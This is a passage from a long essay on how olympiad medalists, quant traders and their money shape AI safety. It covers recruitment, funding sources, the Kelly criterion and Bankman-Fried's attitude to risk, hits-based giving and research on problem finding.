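A more direct approach would be to ask people known to work on AI safety about their backgrounds. The training programme MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 72 people replied, 46% of those who had taken part in its first four programmes. Of the 72, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD, and 68% had published alignment research.

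These degrees tell us very little about contest experience, because a 22-year-old with an IMO gold and one who has never entered a contest would both appear as people with a bachelor's degree. MATS could find out by asking on its application form whether applicants have reached a national olympiad final and whether they have worked at a trading firm. A sample of 72 would give only a rough answer. If seven said they had reached a final, the true share among similar trainees could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. But the programme runs repeatedly, so the sample would soon grow.

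Without such data, people tend to cite individual examples, and there are many. Paul Christiano won an IMO silver medal. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Noam Brown, one of its best-known researchers, both worked as quants, building mathematical models for trading. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reached the American training team for the physics olympiad but not the final team, according to 听雨. Das's tally would not include Amodei because it covers only international medalists.

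Names alone don't show how common the route is, and even full counts would give different impressions depending on whether one starts from medalists or from researchers. If 50 of the 18,000 medalists worked on AI safety and the field had 1,000 researchers, only one medalist in 360 would have taken the route, which would make it look almost unused, but one researcher in 20 would be a medalist. Roughly 130 million children are born each year, so only about one person in 180,000 in these age groups has such a medal. Medalists would therefore be about 9,000 times as common in AI safety as in the general population.

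Even the last figure is less impressive than it seems, because any field that hires people with strong mathematical training will have a far higher proportion of medalists than the general population. A comparison with cryptography or theoretical computer science would be fairer, but nobody seems to have made one.

### Trading firms and AI companies want the same people

In June 2025 Anthropic invited about 150 quants to a rooftop bar in Manhattan, where former hedge fund employees encouraged them to apply for jobs. The company planned a similar evening in London. OpenAI and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, were also recruiting quants. One technology recruiter told Bloomberg that requests from AI and software companies for people with quantitative finance backgrounds had risen by 40% to 50% in the previous 12 to 18 months.

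Noncompete agreements give AI companies an advantage in recruiting traders. Trading firms often make departing employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time, but AI companies usually don't count as competitors. eFinancialCareers' *7 things HFT quants need to know about OpenAI* points out that a trader can therefore start at OpenAI while waiting out the restriction. The same article, relaying a Business Insider report, says OpenAI was offering $3 million to quants with only a few years' experience.

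Pay for beginners is lower but still very high. Amann (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal's *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* that trading firms now make some new graduates offers worth a million dollars. According to the Hindustan Times version, standard packages at the top firms start at $350,000 to $500,000, and one recruiter had occasionally seen $1.5 million. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* gives $450,000 to $650,000 for new PhDs in machine learning and related subjects. The standard ranges are a better guide than the record offers, because much of the evidence for those offers comes from recruiters, who benefit when candidates and employers think pay is soaring.

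There is some evidence that AI companies are gaining on trading firms in recruitment. Daniel Wu, who graduated from Stanford in 2021, interviewed at AI companies but chose a trading firm, partly because it paid more. He told Amann that most of his peers now choose companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. But this is only one person's account. Another quant in the article said that about a third of his PhD lab mates had gone into trading and about as many into technology. Citadel received 108,000 applications for its 2025 internships, 20% more than the year before.

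Trading firms have responded by looking for people earlier. Laura Zhang, a student at MIT, first heard of trading firms at a school maths contest, where one firm was handing out T-shirts and water bottles, and later met traders at her summer maths camp. Some firms also pay for research they may never use. G-Research, a trading firm in London, funds 43 PhD students at British universities and doesn't expect them to join the firm or work on finance. Its head of academic outreach told The Business Times that the firm hopes to improve its reputation among potential recruits.

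Universities have been losing people to companies for much longer. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that 70% of new PhDs in AI-related subjects took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with 20% two decades earlier.

The competition probably makes hiring harder for AI safety non-profits. When MacAskill made his argument for earning to give, a mathematician who turned down a trading job to do research gave up a salary that few other employers could match. Now she may have two such offers, one of them from a company that says it is making AI safe. She could also take that job and earn to give while working there. A small charity that pays $100,000 has to persuade her that she would do much more good outside the company than inside it, which is harder than persuading her that AI safety matters more than market making.

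### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

The largest funder is still Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and which offered to help FTX's grantees in 2022. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The trader's $1 million gift in the earlier comparison was less than 0.25% of Coefficient's spending on AI safety in 2025, so Coefficient spent more than $400 million. It has said publicly that too much of the field's funding comes from one source, and has asked other donors to correct its own blind spots.

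Those donors may turn out to be Anthropic's founders and employees. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates the seven pledges at about $37.8 billion in total, based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient had given to all causes in its history. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. More than 60 current and former employees have also pledged at least 10% of their income, according to Financial Times figures cited in Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*.

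Very little of this money is AI safety funding yet. Nobody can force the founders to keep their promises, the shares could fall, and much of the money may go to global health or politics. But a small share of it would be enough to change the field. If the founders gave away 5% of the $37.8 billion each year and a quarter of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $470 million a year, which is probably close to or more than what Coefficient spent in 2025.

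Some organisations will not take the money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives because it would be judging its own donors. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from the companies. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, but it is reasonable to expect people who own shares in an AI company to be slow to fund a campaign to stop AI development.

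Trading is much less visible among the present funders. Some traders give, but even a generous one may give very little directly to AI safety, as Gordon-Brown's donations show. If twenty traders each gave the field $1 million a year, the total would be less than 5% of what Coefficient spent in 2025. Even the roughly $32 million that AI safety received from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 would be less than 8% of that spending.

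Far more trading money goes into AI as investment than into AI safety as donations. In 2026 Jane Street invested $1 billion in CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers for AI, and agreed to spend $6 billion on CoreWeave's services, according to eFinancialCareers. It also still holds shares in Anthropic. Its partners may give some of the profits away, and a few may give to AI safety, but the firm made these deals to earn money and improve its trading.

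It will also become harder to decide what counts as trading money. If a quant leaves Jane Street for Anthropic and donates her Anthropic shares five years later, the money comes from an AI company, though she may have taken up the idea of earning to give as a trader.

### Investing on a belief about AI

Some people now invest on the belief that AI will advance very quickly. In a comment under its own newsletter, Manifund listed some obvious choices for them, including Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the funds Situational Awareness and VARA. Situational Awareness shares its name with Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the arrival of superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner had been on the Future Fund's team.

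The comment was part of an argument about MacAskill's proposal that large donors invest their money now and give it away after an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Manifund expected large gains from these investments, but even larger ones from giving now. A reader doubted that the returns were so predictable, and said that if they were, everyone who could follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to Jane Street instead. A trader would similarly ask why the bargain is still available if it's so obvious.

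A donor who invests her money to give later can lose influence even if the investment does very well. Suppose she has $1 million and earns 25% a year for four years, ending up with about $2.4 million. If Anthropic's founders and staff have by then increased the field's budget fivefold, her money will pay for about half as large a share of it as it would today. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new diseases, similarly argued that his own donations were worth more before Anthropic's money arrived. Waiting makes more sense for a donor who thinks later research, perhaps helped by better AI, will be several times as productive per dollar.

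A fund's profits belong to its managers and clients, and they fund AI safety only when someone donates them. There seems to be no public record of how much these two funds' investors have given.

### A rough estimate

The number of researchers is less certain than the amount of money. If about twenty international medalists work on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, other employers might bring the total to between 30 and 100, with 50 as a middle guess. National finalists are far more numerous than medalists. In 2015 the American training camp took 54 students for a team of six, or eight others for each team member. If those others were half as likely as medalists to go into AI safety, there would be four of them in the field for every medalist. With 50 medalists, that would make 250 olympiad alumni in total.

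In a field of 1,500 people, that would be one researcher in six. The size of the field is also a guess, as is almost every other step in the estimate, so the true share could easily be one in twenty or one in three. This share would include people who won a medal at seventeen and became interested in AI ten years later for reasons unrelated to contests. Former traders are probably much rarer, perhaps one researcher in fifty, though there is even less evidence for that figure.

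The best guess is that people who made their fortunes in trading provide between 1% and 5% of AI safety funding, or about $5 million to $25 million a year if the total is around $500 million. A share above 10% would be surprising, because donations that large usually attract attention, although the Jane Street employees who gave $20 million to Emergent Ventures stayed anonymous. The estimate could also go out of date quickly. One trader giving an additional $50 million a year would at least triple the amount that comes from traders, and Bankman-Fried made a change of that kind within a few months.

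## Expected value, bet sizing and risk in AI safety

While he was still rich, Bankman-Fried often explained to interviewers why he took large risks. In a conversation recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. A Benthamite, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Risk neutrality means ranking choices by expected value alone, however widely the outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

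### Double or nothing

Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't affect each other, because people from one might have settled the other anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was real. Setting those doubts aside, he was willing to play (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022, transcript).

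One round yields 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, a gain of 2%, and ten rounds yield 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 Earths. But anything is left after ten rounds only if all ten go well, which has a probability of 0.51¹⁰, about 0.12%, or one in 840. The average is above one because that rare case leaves 1,024 Earths. After twenty rounds, the average is nearly 1.5 Earths, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 700,000.

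Cowen objected that the game would lead to nonexistence, and compared it to the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, paying $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance halves each time the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. Bankman-Fried answered that the Earth game might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence". Over ten rounds, the chance of that is about 1 in 840. When Cowen asked what he found hard to accept in his own philosophy, Bankman-Fried mentioned only infinite amounts of happiness, which can't be ranked by expected value.

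### The Kelly criterion

Gamblers can usually bet less, an option Cowen did not offer. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956), a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who receives tips about baseball games over an unreliable wire. If he bets everything on every tip, he maximises his expected capital but is certain to go broke if he continues long enough. Kelly worked out how much the gambler should bet for his money to grow as fast as possible in the long run.

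Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction *f* of her money on each of a series of even-odds bets, and wins each with probability *p*. A win multiplies her money by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets she wins a proportion close to *p*, so her average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

*g*(*f*) = *p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is largest where its slope is zero, when *p*/(1 + *f*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 51% chance of winning, she should stake 2% of her money each time. The table shows what each dollar becomes after 1,000 such bets.

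| Stake on each bet | Average result | Typical (median) result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.22 | $1.16 |
| 2% | $1.49 | $1.22 |
| 4% | $2.22 | $1.00 |
| 10% | $7.37 | $0.05 |
| 100% | about $400 million | $0 |

The average outcome always rises with the stake, because a few extremely lucky gamblers make up for everyone else. The typical gambler does best at 2%. Even though every bet is in her favour, she only breaks even at 4% and loses nearly everything at 10%.

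Economists can reach the same 2% by asking how much the money is worth to her. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of her wealth adds the same amount to her well-being, so going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000. If she has *w* dollars before a bet, her expected utility afterwards is

*p* log(*w*(1 + *f*)) + (1 − *p*) log(*w*(1 − *f*)) = log *w* + *g*(*f*).

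She can't change log *w*, so she maximises *g*(*f*), as Kelly did. Ferguson proves in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* that the rule stays optimal for her even if the odds change from one bet to the next. Because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, she would never stake everything on an uncertain bet and would refuse even one round of Cowen's game.

Kelly insisted that his rule had nothing to do with how gamblers value money. He chose the logarithm because logarithms of gains and losses add up over repeated bets, so luck evens out. The LessWrong post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* disputes this, arguing that the best reasons for using the rule depend on logarithmic utility. The post's argument is stronger when the number of bets is limited. Kelly granted that if the game stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how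 the gambler compares being broke with being rich. Someone who values the thousandth Earth as much as the first makes no mathematical error by playing ten rounds.

Kelly also described a case where a gambler should bet everything. The gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week, but he may not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet next week. A donor choosing a charity for the part of her salary she gives away each year is much like this gambler. A donor who is investing a fortune to give away later is in the position of Kelly's other gambler, who reinvests his winnings.

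### Why one donor might take more risk

Most people have good reason to be careful with their own money, since a second million does less for them than the first. In a 2022 interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours and Bankman-Fried discussed whether this applies to donors. Wiblin said that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone keeping the money, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He thought donors could spend at least $100 billion before running out of things worth paying for. 80,000 Hours has since added a note saying it no longer endorses presenting him as a good example.

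Bankman-Fried had given a more mathematical version in a Twitter thread in December 2020. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) quotes it at length. In his example, someone with $100,000 can make a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins only one time in ten. The Kelly criterion suggests betting about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would bet more like $50,000, because an altruist cares about the trillions of dollars in the world, not just his own wealth. If the world has *T* dollars and he adds a much smaller sum *d*, then log(*T* + *d*) is almost exactly log *T* + *d*/*T*, which is linear in *d*. So even if the world's money has logarithmic utility, he should be nearly risk-neutral about his own small part of it.

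The algebra is correct, but it applies only to small donors. Suppose AI safety donors have $100 million in total, the value of this money is logarithmic, and somebody offers them the 51% bet. The Kelly stake for the whole field is $2 million. A donor with $1 million can therefore bet all of it, and the field would benefit if somebody else bet another million. A donor with $50 million should also bet only $2 million, or 4% of her money. If she bets all of it, the field ends up with either $150 million or $50 million, and on a logarithmic scale the loss is about 1.7 times as large as the gain.

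Bankman-Fried was in the second donor's position. Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to projects meant to help the distant future. His donations were small compared with government spending or all global health funding, but not compared with AI safety funding.

### Correlated donors and losses that fall on others

Even small donors should worry about risk if they all lose money at the same time. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, a 2013 post, Paul Christiano presents the argument for risk neutrality and then questions it. Fifty donors who each stake $1 million on the same coin toss are together making a $50 million bet. Most investors own roughly the same mix of shares, so when one donor loses 10% in a bad year, the others do too, and their charities have 10% less to spend.

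Christiano still concluded that altruists should buy risky assets. Shares have historically returned so much more than safe investments that even someone with logarithmic utility should hold plenty of them, and he suspected that other altruists were being too cautious. He made an exception for supporters of rare causes, which in 2013 included AI safety. He thought they should spread their money roughly as Kelly recommends.

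Phil Trammell had once argued that philanthropists might even borrow to invest, but he became more cautious after FTX failed. In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, he notes that large American foundations tend to keep around 70% of their money in shares and other equity, with some of the rest in cash and bonds, and he thinks they may be right. A philanthropist can be risk-neutral about the good she does, even enough to accept a bet like Cowen's, and still invest carefully, because her last million dollars will usually do less good than her first.

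How quickly the value of extra spending falls is partly a question of fact. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the foundation had estimated this for the charities GiveWell recommends, and found that a 10% increase in spending lowered the value of the next dollar by 3.8%. Logarithmic utility would imply a fall of about 10%. On the 51% bet, donors who used the lower figure would stake about 5% of their combined money, compared with 2% under the Kelly criterion. That difference matters when choosing between shares and bonds, but neither figure comes close to justifying betting everything. The estimate comes from global health, where charities can usually buy more of the same thing. In AI safety, the next project may be much worse than the last if the best researchers already have jobs.

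Tomasik argues that risk aversion becomes rational when a start-up charity has only a few willing funders, because it needs enough money to start at all. If a research group costs $500,000 a year to run, it is much better off with $500,000 this year and next than with $1 million this year and nothing afterwards, because its staff would leave when the funding stopped.

All these calculations assume that donors bet their own money. FTX's customers had not agreed to any bet, and in Cowen's game one man's decision to bet could kill eight billion people. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a court reporter's account in which the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried recalled that game and said that Bankman-Fried would gamble with "the continued existence of life on earth". A donor can be risk-neutral about their own donations and still think that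 people should have a say before anyone gambles with their savings or their lives.

Some losses are also permanent. A bankrupt donor can start again, or somebody else can fund the same work, but neither is possible after human extinction. A strict maximiser of expected value would treat this only as a reason to assign extinction a larger loss, but nobody would be left after extinction to correct that estimate if it were wrong.

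### What philosophers say about long shots

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about how outcomes are spread as well as their average value. The usual theory of rational choice says to pick the option with the highest average once you have put the right value on every outcome. Under Buchak's rule, you start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 51% chance gets a weight of 26%. Such a person would value one round of Cowen's game at 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths, which is less than the one Earth they already have. They can therefore refuse to play without claiming that the second Earth is worth less than the first.

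In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that someone who maximises expected value will normally give everything to the single best charity, but a cautious person may have good reason to divide her money among several. Critics reply that people who follow cautious rules like this can make a series of choices that each seem sensible to them but lead to a result they would have rejected at the start. Buchak's view seems closer to how careful people behave, though that doesn't settle whether they are right.

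Caution about risk can make extinction look better than survival. Suppose the long-term future has a 60% chance of being wonderful, worth +100, and a 40% chance of being miserable, worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of carrying on is +20. A cautious person who squares the probability of the better outcome values it at −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, and so would prefer extinction. Most people would reject the squaring rule or the 40% estimate before accepting that conclusion. Richard Pettigrew explores this problem in *Longtermism risk and extinction*. One reader noted that it also matters for AI strategy, because a person's attitude to risk affects which outcomes of advanced AI they should work hardest to avoid.

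Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to weigh probabilities against payoffs without running into problems. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She may swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then swap that for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers her chance of getting it, but after 5,000 swaps she has less than a 1% chance of surviving the night.

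She can take every swap, which seems reckless. She can stop somewhere and refuse ten times as much life because of a tiny extra risk, which seems timid. Or she can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory must accept one of these options, and that all three are hard to believe. Bankman-Fried took the reckless option, but people who find his answer absurd still have to choose one of the others. Beckstead had worked on this problem before he ran the Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money, so he knew the difficulties with Bankman-Fried's philosophy well.

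### Hits-based giving

Few funders have gone as far as Bankman-Fried, but many in AI safety accept a high chance of failure on each grant. Holden Karnofsky defended this approach in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), comparing Open Philanthropy to a venture capital firm, which expects most of its investments to disappoint and a few to make up for the rest. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* makes a similar case to individual donors. It criticises even effective altruists for favouring reliable charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation over riskier choices such as MIRI.

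The approach works much better for a fund than for one person. Suppose one grant in 25 turns out to be a great success. A donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no great successes at all. A fund that makes a hundred has less than a 2% chance, so it can judge each grant by expected value and still be fairly confident about the total. The $28,000 for printed copies of HPMOR was a typical grant of this kind, too small to do the fund much damage if the books changed nobody's life. (The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for them, has since closed, and its parent organisation has started a Transformative AI Fund with full-time staff.)

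A hundred grants give much less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. If most go to people who know one another and share a theory of how AI will develop, the fund has mostly bet on that theory. Failed grants can also do harm, which a venture capitalist doesn't have to consider because she can lose only what she invested. If 4% of grants do 100 units of good, 10% do 50 units of damage by speeding up dangerous research, and the others do nothing, the average grant does 1 unit of net damage.

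The results of very large grants can't average out. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined the company's board. The foundation hoped to influence how a leading AI developer treated safety. Only a handful of such developers existed, so it could not make a hundred similar grants and wait for four to succeed. It is still hard to say whether the money made OpenAI safer or mainly helped it grow.

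Karnofsky also warned against taking expected value too literally in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published in September 2022, two months before FTX failed. He argued that anyone who maximises one thing will tend to sacrifice everything else, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists try to do the most good, but none of them can say exactly what that means. He thought most of them avoided disaster because they were moderate people who also cared about honesty and other ordinary values. This is consistent with his defence of hits-based giving, because a foundation can risk money on long shots without being dishonest. Someone who lies to fund more of them sacrifices honesty, which he probably left out of his calculation.

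### Joining AI companies or opposing them

The largest bet in the field is the decision to build advanced AI to make it safer. Anthropic describes this as "a calculated bet" in its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants its model to behave. The company believes powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost the opposite, and want governments to stop everyone from building it.

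Anthropic and MIRI could disagree as strongly as they do even if both were risk-neutral. Suppose a safety-minded company lowers the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if its rivals copy its precautions, and raises it by one point if they race harder instead. If the chance of being copied is 40%, the company reduces the risk by 0.2 points on average. If the chance is 30%, it increases the risk by 0.1 points. Nobody can measure that chance well enough to tell 30% from 40%, so whether a researcher should join the company or campaign against it can depend on a guess.

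Yudkowsky thinks disaster from AI is likely, and someone who believes that can want AI companies to stop without holding an unusual theory of risk. MIRI's case also does not rely on the tiny probabilities that worried Beckstead and Thomas. Yudkowsky has long rejected the argument that people should work on AI because a minuscule chance of extinction, multiplied by an enormous number of lives, gives a large expected loss.

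### Whether traders brought the attitude

The field's case for taking risks appears to predate the influence of traders such as Bankman-Fried, who had worked at Jane Street. *Risk aversion*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference guide, cites an 80,000 Hours article from January 2012 in which Carl Shulman argued that people who want to do good can gain more from risky careers. That was five years before Alameda existed and a year before Bankman-Fried met MacAskill. The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes similar advice from 80,000 Hours, which reasons that ten times as much money won't make a person ten times happier, but helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one. This argument is about ethics and doesn't depend on trading experience. The blogger still rejects the repeated double-or-nothing bet.

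Bankman-Fried's account also suggests that philosophy influenced him. He grew up with a mother whom Cowen described as a famous consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results). He told Cowen that utilitarians turn things into numbers and decide which number is biggest. His colleague Caroline Ellison once wrote on her blog that people who avoid double-or-nothing bets were "lame and not EAs". She was at least partly joking, but she associated such bets with effective altruists rather than traders.

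Traders mostly learn to guard against ruin. Kelly's rule spread from gambling into finance partly through the mathematician Edward Thorp, who used it to size his blackjack bets and later applied it to securities (Thorp 2006). Jane Street's betting games for interns reflect the same caution. Hobart, writing three months before FTX failed, joked that experienced traders are obsessed with risk because those who weren't had been fired. Jane Street also buys crash insurance, which loses money in most years but provides cash in a crash, when other traders are desperate to sell. The insurance therefore helps the firm make money as well as protecting it from ruin.

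Haghani and White, who both work in finance, say they have never met anyone who made important financial decisions with close to zero aversion to risk. Their example is an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth, and the Kelly criterion gives almost exactly 1%. Someone who invested a fifth of their wealth twenty times in a row would have an 82% chance of losing about 99% of it. Bankman-Fried's stated principles implied that he should invest all his wealth the first time.

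His Twitter thread is the strongest evidence against blaming traders. It shows that he knew the Kelly criterion, which traders use to size bets, and correctly worked out what it recommended, but chose to bet five times as much for an altruistic reason.

Trading may still have contributed. A junior trader at a large firm should be nearly risk-neutral about a $10,000 trade, because the firm has billions and other people limit its total risk. This is the small donor's argument, and it is correct inside the firm. If she leaves to run her own company, she keeps the habit of taking every favourable bet but loses the colleagues who would have limited its size. Trading also gave Bankman-Fried far more money to gamble with than a philosopher would have had. Hobart noticed a "weirdly high overlap" between quantitative finance and effective altruism, and attributed some of it to a shared way of thinking.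 If he's right, many of the traders who became donors would have liked the argument for risk neutrality no matter who made it.

### The argument over Anthropic shares

Donors have been arguing about risk again since 2025, because so much of the money that may go to AI safety is in the shares of one company, Anthropic. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion by the summer of 2026. When employees could sell some of their shares in April 2026, buyers could not get as many as they wanted, because employees preferred to keep them.

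Some advisers now tell these donors that they take too much risk with their wealth, which they keep in a single volatile share, and too little with their giving, which goes only to charities with the strongest evidence. These advisers recommend selling some shares and making bolder grants. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied around 26,000 American shares going back to 1926 and found that most had done worse than short-term government debt, while 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain. In July 2026 AI hardware and chip companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. People who kept their Anthropic shares can reply that they have been right so far, and that anyone who diversified in 2025 has much less to give.

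The case for selling is stronger when donors take one another into account. Suppose AI safety donors have $10 billion between them, $8 billion of it in Anthropic shares, and the shares will either triple or fall by three quarters. A donor with $10 million of these shares who considers only her own expected wealth should keep them unless the chance of a fall is above 73%. But each of her dollars will be more valuable if the shares fall, leaving the field with $4 billion, than if they triple, leaving it with $26 billion. With logarithmic utility over the field's total wealth, she should sell if the chance of a fall is above 29%.

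Readers raised a counterargument with Trammell. AI companies will probably do best if AI advances quickly, which may be when safety work is most urgent. If each dollar did three times as much good in that case as you would expect from the size of the field's budget alone, the donor should keep her shares unless the chance of them falling was above about 55%. So she has to estimate what the shares are worth, what other donors own, and how useful money will be when AI is advancing fast, and market prices can help her only with the first.

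Donors also disagree about how much risk to take with their grants. When one adviser recommended keeping most donations in safe, well-tested charities and using the rest for riskier ones, a reader asked why anyone should keep a safe core rather than give everything to the project with the highest expected value. The adviser answered that this was defensible for someone who could tolerate it, but that he would still back several projects. For a donor who gives a few thousand dollars a year, the reader is probably right, because other people's donations already spread the risk. An Anthropic founder with several billion dollars to give away would be supplying much of the field's budget, and so can't rely on other donors to spread the risk.

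## Solving set problems and finding new ones

A donor can spread money over many projects, but somebody still has to decide which questions those projects should answer. Maths contests give little practice at this. In 2012, some LessWrong readers thought contests were too narrow. If they were right, a field that recruits through contests may answer questions quickly but be poor at choosing which ones to work on.

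### The art students and the still life

In psychology, "problem finding" means deciding which question to work on and stating it well. Jacob Getzels of the University of Chicago thought that creative scientists differed from their colleagues more in noticing new problems than in solving them.

Getzels and his student Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi sorted problems by how clear the question is at the start, how much of the method people already know, and how much they agree on what counts as a good answer. All three are settled in a presented problem, such as a textbook exercise, while a discovered problem still needs somebody to work out the question. An IMO problem is much closer to a textbook exercise, although the contestant has to find the method.

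In a 1971 study, reprinted in Csikszentmihalyi (2014), *The Systems Model of Creativity*, they tested the idea on 31 male students at a leading art school. Each student came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, among them a bunch of grapes, a gear shift and a velvet hat. He arranged any of them on a second table and drew for as long as he liked, while an observer took notes and photographs. Five artists and critics then rated the drawings for originality and craftsmanship without knowing who had made them.

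| What the student did | Correlation with originality | Correlation with craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Handled many of the objects | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Chose objects that few others chose | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Explored the objects before drawing | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Settled the drawing's structure late | 0.08 | −0.18 |
| Rearranged objects or changed materials while drawing | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Departed from the arrangement on the table | 0.61 | 0.37 |

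(A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.)

Students who explored more before they started made drawings that the judges found more original, but not reliably better crafted. The combined score for exploring beforehand correlated with originality at 0.54, though with only 31 students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.75. The judges also agreed only weakly with one another. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching a lot of objects makes anyone original.

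In the introduction to the 2014 book, Csikszentmihalyi describes the result more dramatically than his data support. He recalls that drawings whose final form was recognisable from the first strokes got lower ratings than drawings that changed along the way. But in the 1971 paper, originality was strongly related to departing from the objects on the table and had almost no relation to settling the structure late.

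Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them. Of the 11 who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art altogether, according to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Sawyer, a former student of Csikszentmihalyi, calls the findings decisive, but 11 people is a small sample. After 18 years, some of the most promising students in the wider project were teaching or selling real estate, and one was a plumbing contractor. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that a creative career also depends on the people who judge the work.

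Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels said that their study could not show whether the same holds in mathematics. If it does, and if finding and solving problems are largely separate skills, then choosing people by contest results would make a field neither worse nor much better at finding problems. Testing the stronger claim, that years of training on set problems weaken the ability to find new ones, would require a different experiment that tests people before and after the training.

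### Two cultures in mathematics

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Timothy Gowers, the Fields medalist who commented on MIRI's draft in 2012, divides mathematicians into problem-solvers and theory-builders. Problem-solvers want to understand mathematics so that they can solve more problems, while theory-builders solve problems to understand mathematics better. Most mathematicians see some value in both aims but care more about one.

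Gowers's example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer that he hardly ever began with a problem. Atiyah said he would "just move around in the mathematical waters" and talk to people until interesting questions came up. Gowers's example of a problem-solver is Paul Erdős, who solved many problems and left behind an enormous number of new ones.

One of Erdős's arguments shows what problem-solvers value. The problem is whether there can be a party of 100 people at which no ten all know one another and no ten are all strangers. Working out a list of acquaintances by hand is impractical, so Erdős's method is to toss a coin for each pair of guests to decide whether they know each other.

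Ten people make 45 pairs. The chance that all 45 coins land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about one in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten guests from 100, so a random party contains about 0.98 groups of ten whose coins all match, on average. Each party has a whole number of these groups, so an average below one means that some parties have none. This proves that such a party is possible without working out who should know whom.

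According to Gowers, the proof is famous because it taught mathematicians a general principle, roughly that when the best arrangement seems to be evenly spread out, a random one will often do well. He argues that principles like this unify combinatorics as big theorems unify other subjects. He was defending combinatorics against mathematicians who saw it as a collection of clever puzzles, and critics of olympiads make a similar complaint about contest problems.

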